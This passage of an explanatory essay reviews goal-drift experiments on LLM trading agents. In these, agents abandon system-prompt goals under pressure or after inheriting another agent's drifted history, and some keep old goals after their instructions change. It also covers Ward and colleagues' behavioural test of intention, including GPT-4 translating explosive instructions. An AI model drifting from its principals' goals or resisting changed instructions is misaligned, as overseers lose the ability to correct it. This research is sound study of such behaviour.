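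The drift score compares how the agent spent its budget with and without this pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent into suitable stocks when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other, greatly reduced the drift in every case. So a goal kept as text can guide an agent quite firmly, depending on how it is worded.

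In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit as a subgoal until the firm's assets reached a certain value, and then return to cutting emissions. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, profit was a goal relative to a condition, and the agent should have dropped it once the condition no longer held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters and its context had grown past 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

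The agents failed more often by keeping old stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong new ones. After long periods of profit-seeking, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but increasingly held on to the wrong ones. This is a failure of revision in the sense used earlier, because the agent changed its goal but kept the stocks that had served the old one.

Arike and colleagues altered the agents' histories to find the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, the agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that the models tend to continue patterns in their own histories, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation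 were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test on newer models. Under 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to its goal. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. They also tried changing the system prompt partway through a run and giving a user instruction that directly conflicted with it.

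| Test | Models that reliably followed the system prompt | Models that often did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from news and emails | All except GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from an agent that had drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| New goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters | GPT models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it |
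| Contrary instruction from the user | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning |

In the takeover test, the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude resisted better than the standard ones. They usually identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it fully. After a long subgoal phase, most models also put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, despite instructions to use the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten quarters in the longest version of that test. A model's obedience to the system prompt over a user poorly predicted whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B ranked third on obedience but drifted readily when it inherited a bad record.

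The changed system prompt reveals the most about commitment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept to its goal under pressure, as a committed agent should, but also kept to the old goal after its instructions had changed. Arike and colleagues had already noted that an agent can look steadfast under pressure simply by repeating its earlier responses. An intention comes with conditions for giving it up, and steadiness alone doesn't show that an agent has such conditions. Menon and colleagues add that drift-resistant agents may be harder to correct, which would be a serious problem if their goals were bad.

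The trading tests used 10 runs per condition, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Menon and colleagues also tested an agent in a hospital emergency room, where it had to put insured patients first while under pressure from messages and deaths to treat the sickest first. They found that the influence of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would drift in ordinary office work.

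### Would the agent have acted otherwise?

These experiments test whether an agent keeps a goal it was given. Often an observer instead wants to know what the agent was trying to achieve. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test that doesn't require access to the agent's stated plans. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome.

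Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. But he would still have wanted the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The same test gives Bratman's verdict on Strategic Bomber. It also handles the dental patient without adding a world in which fillings never hurt, because she would still want the filling if she were sure to have the pain anyway.

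People often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 5 units. She gains 4 from helping people, 4 from looking generous and 4 from a tax deduction, for a net gain of 7. If one of these benefits were guaranteed without the gift, keeping her money would be worth only 4. If two were guaranteed, it would be worth 8. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so each benefit belongs to at least one set and Alice intended all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter but doesn't care about it, so it belongs to none of these sets and she didn't intend to get it.

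The formal version uses a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others. An agent following policy π intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if there is another policy π′ such that

E(*U* under π) ≤ E(*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set would do. *U* is the agent's utility. The full definition also limits the guarantee to particular circumstances, so that an agent does not count as intending a result that would have come about by chance.

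Nobody can read off a neural network's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and switches policy only when it gains from switching. BDI logics offer no such test for a trained network, because they mostly treat intention as a basic notion and do not easily accommodate learning from data.

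The clearest application is to the video game CoinRun. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed its route.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about aspirin, the model urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the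 user to make explosives. But perhaps the model had not recognised the instructions until it saw the name, or perhaps the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added message did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

These early demonstrations used single exchanges with a model from 2023 and did not measure rates. The later goal-drift experiments ran repeated trials. Arike, Menon and their colleagues were measuring adherence to a given goal rather than applying this definition, but their subgoal test comes close to applying it. Once the firm's assets reach the target, an agent that sought profit only to reach the target should stop pursuing profit. If it keeps the profitable stocks, either it had some other reason for buying them or it does not adapt well enough for the test to apply.

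Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. They suggest that choosing a whole policy commits the agent to its later decisions. But an agent may follow a policy of changing direction at every new message. By their definition, it could intend each of its actions without having anything Bratman would recognise as a plan.

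### Old ideas under new names

Many companies now call language-model agents "agentic AI". Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that the term mostly renames the intelligent agents that researchers have studied for decades. By the mid-1990s, researchers had defined an agent as a computer system that acts flexibly and autonomously in its surroundings to meet its design objectives. They had also worked on how agents should communicate, negotiate and decide whom to trust. Botti worries that developers who ignore this work will spend years rediscovering it.

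Bădică and colleagues agree that the new terms are largely branding, but they think language models change how an agent gets its behaviour. Programmers used to write an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, whereas much of this now comes from training that nobody can easily inspect. Bădică and colleagues also report a warning from other researchers that many systems marketed as groups of cooperating agents may lack the real autonomy and social interaction that the term originally implied.

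These positions conflict less than they seem to. Botti's argument is stronger for the general idea of an agent than for BDI, but that general idea is broad enough to include a thermostat, one of Botti's own examples. A designer can always relabel a context as beliefs and a list of steps as intentions, as both Nowaczyk and Walker and colleagues do, but the labels do not make the agent resist reconsidering those steps or rule out options that conflict with them. If the designer adds rules for adopting, monitoring and dropping plans, as Nowaczyk recommends, the result could more reasonably be called BDI under another name.

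The opposite claim, that learned systems have no commitments, is also too general. Bratman identified intentions by their role in an agent's reasoning, so a trained network could in principle have them without a separate data structure labelled "intentions". In one simulated trading firm, GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure, dropped it when the system prompt changed, and revised the holdings that no longer fitted. In that setting, at least, it did much of what an agent with intentions should do. Most older BDI programs also fall short of the theory they are based on, because they lack Bratman's filter.

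Explicit programs record the conditions under which the agent will stop pursuing a goal. An engineer can read the failure condition of a CANPLAN2 goal before running the program, but can only learn when GPT-5.1 would drop a goal by testing it in many situations. A hybrid delivery robot could store the goal "reagents at chemistry" in ordinary code, with cancellation by the chemist as a reason to drop it, and refuse any move that conflicted with the goal until then. But if the chemist wrote "don't rush, we may not need them after all", the language model would still have to judge whether that was a cancellation.
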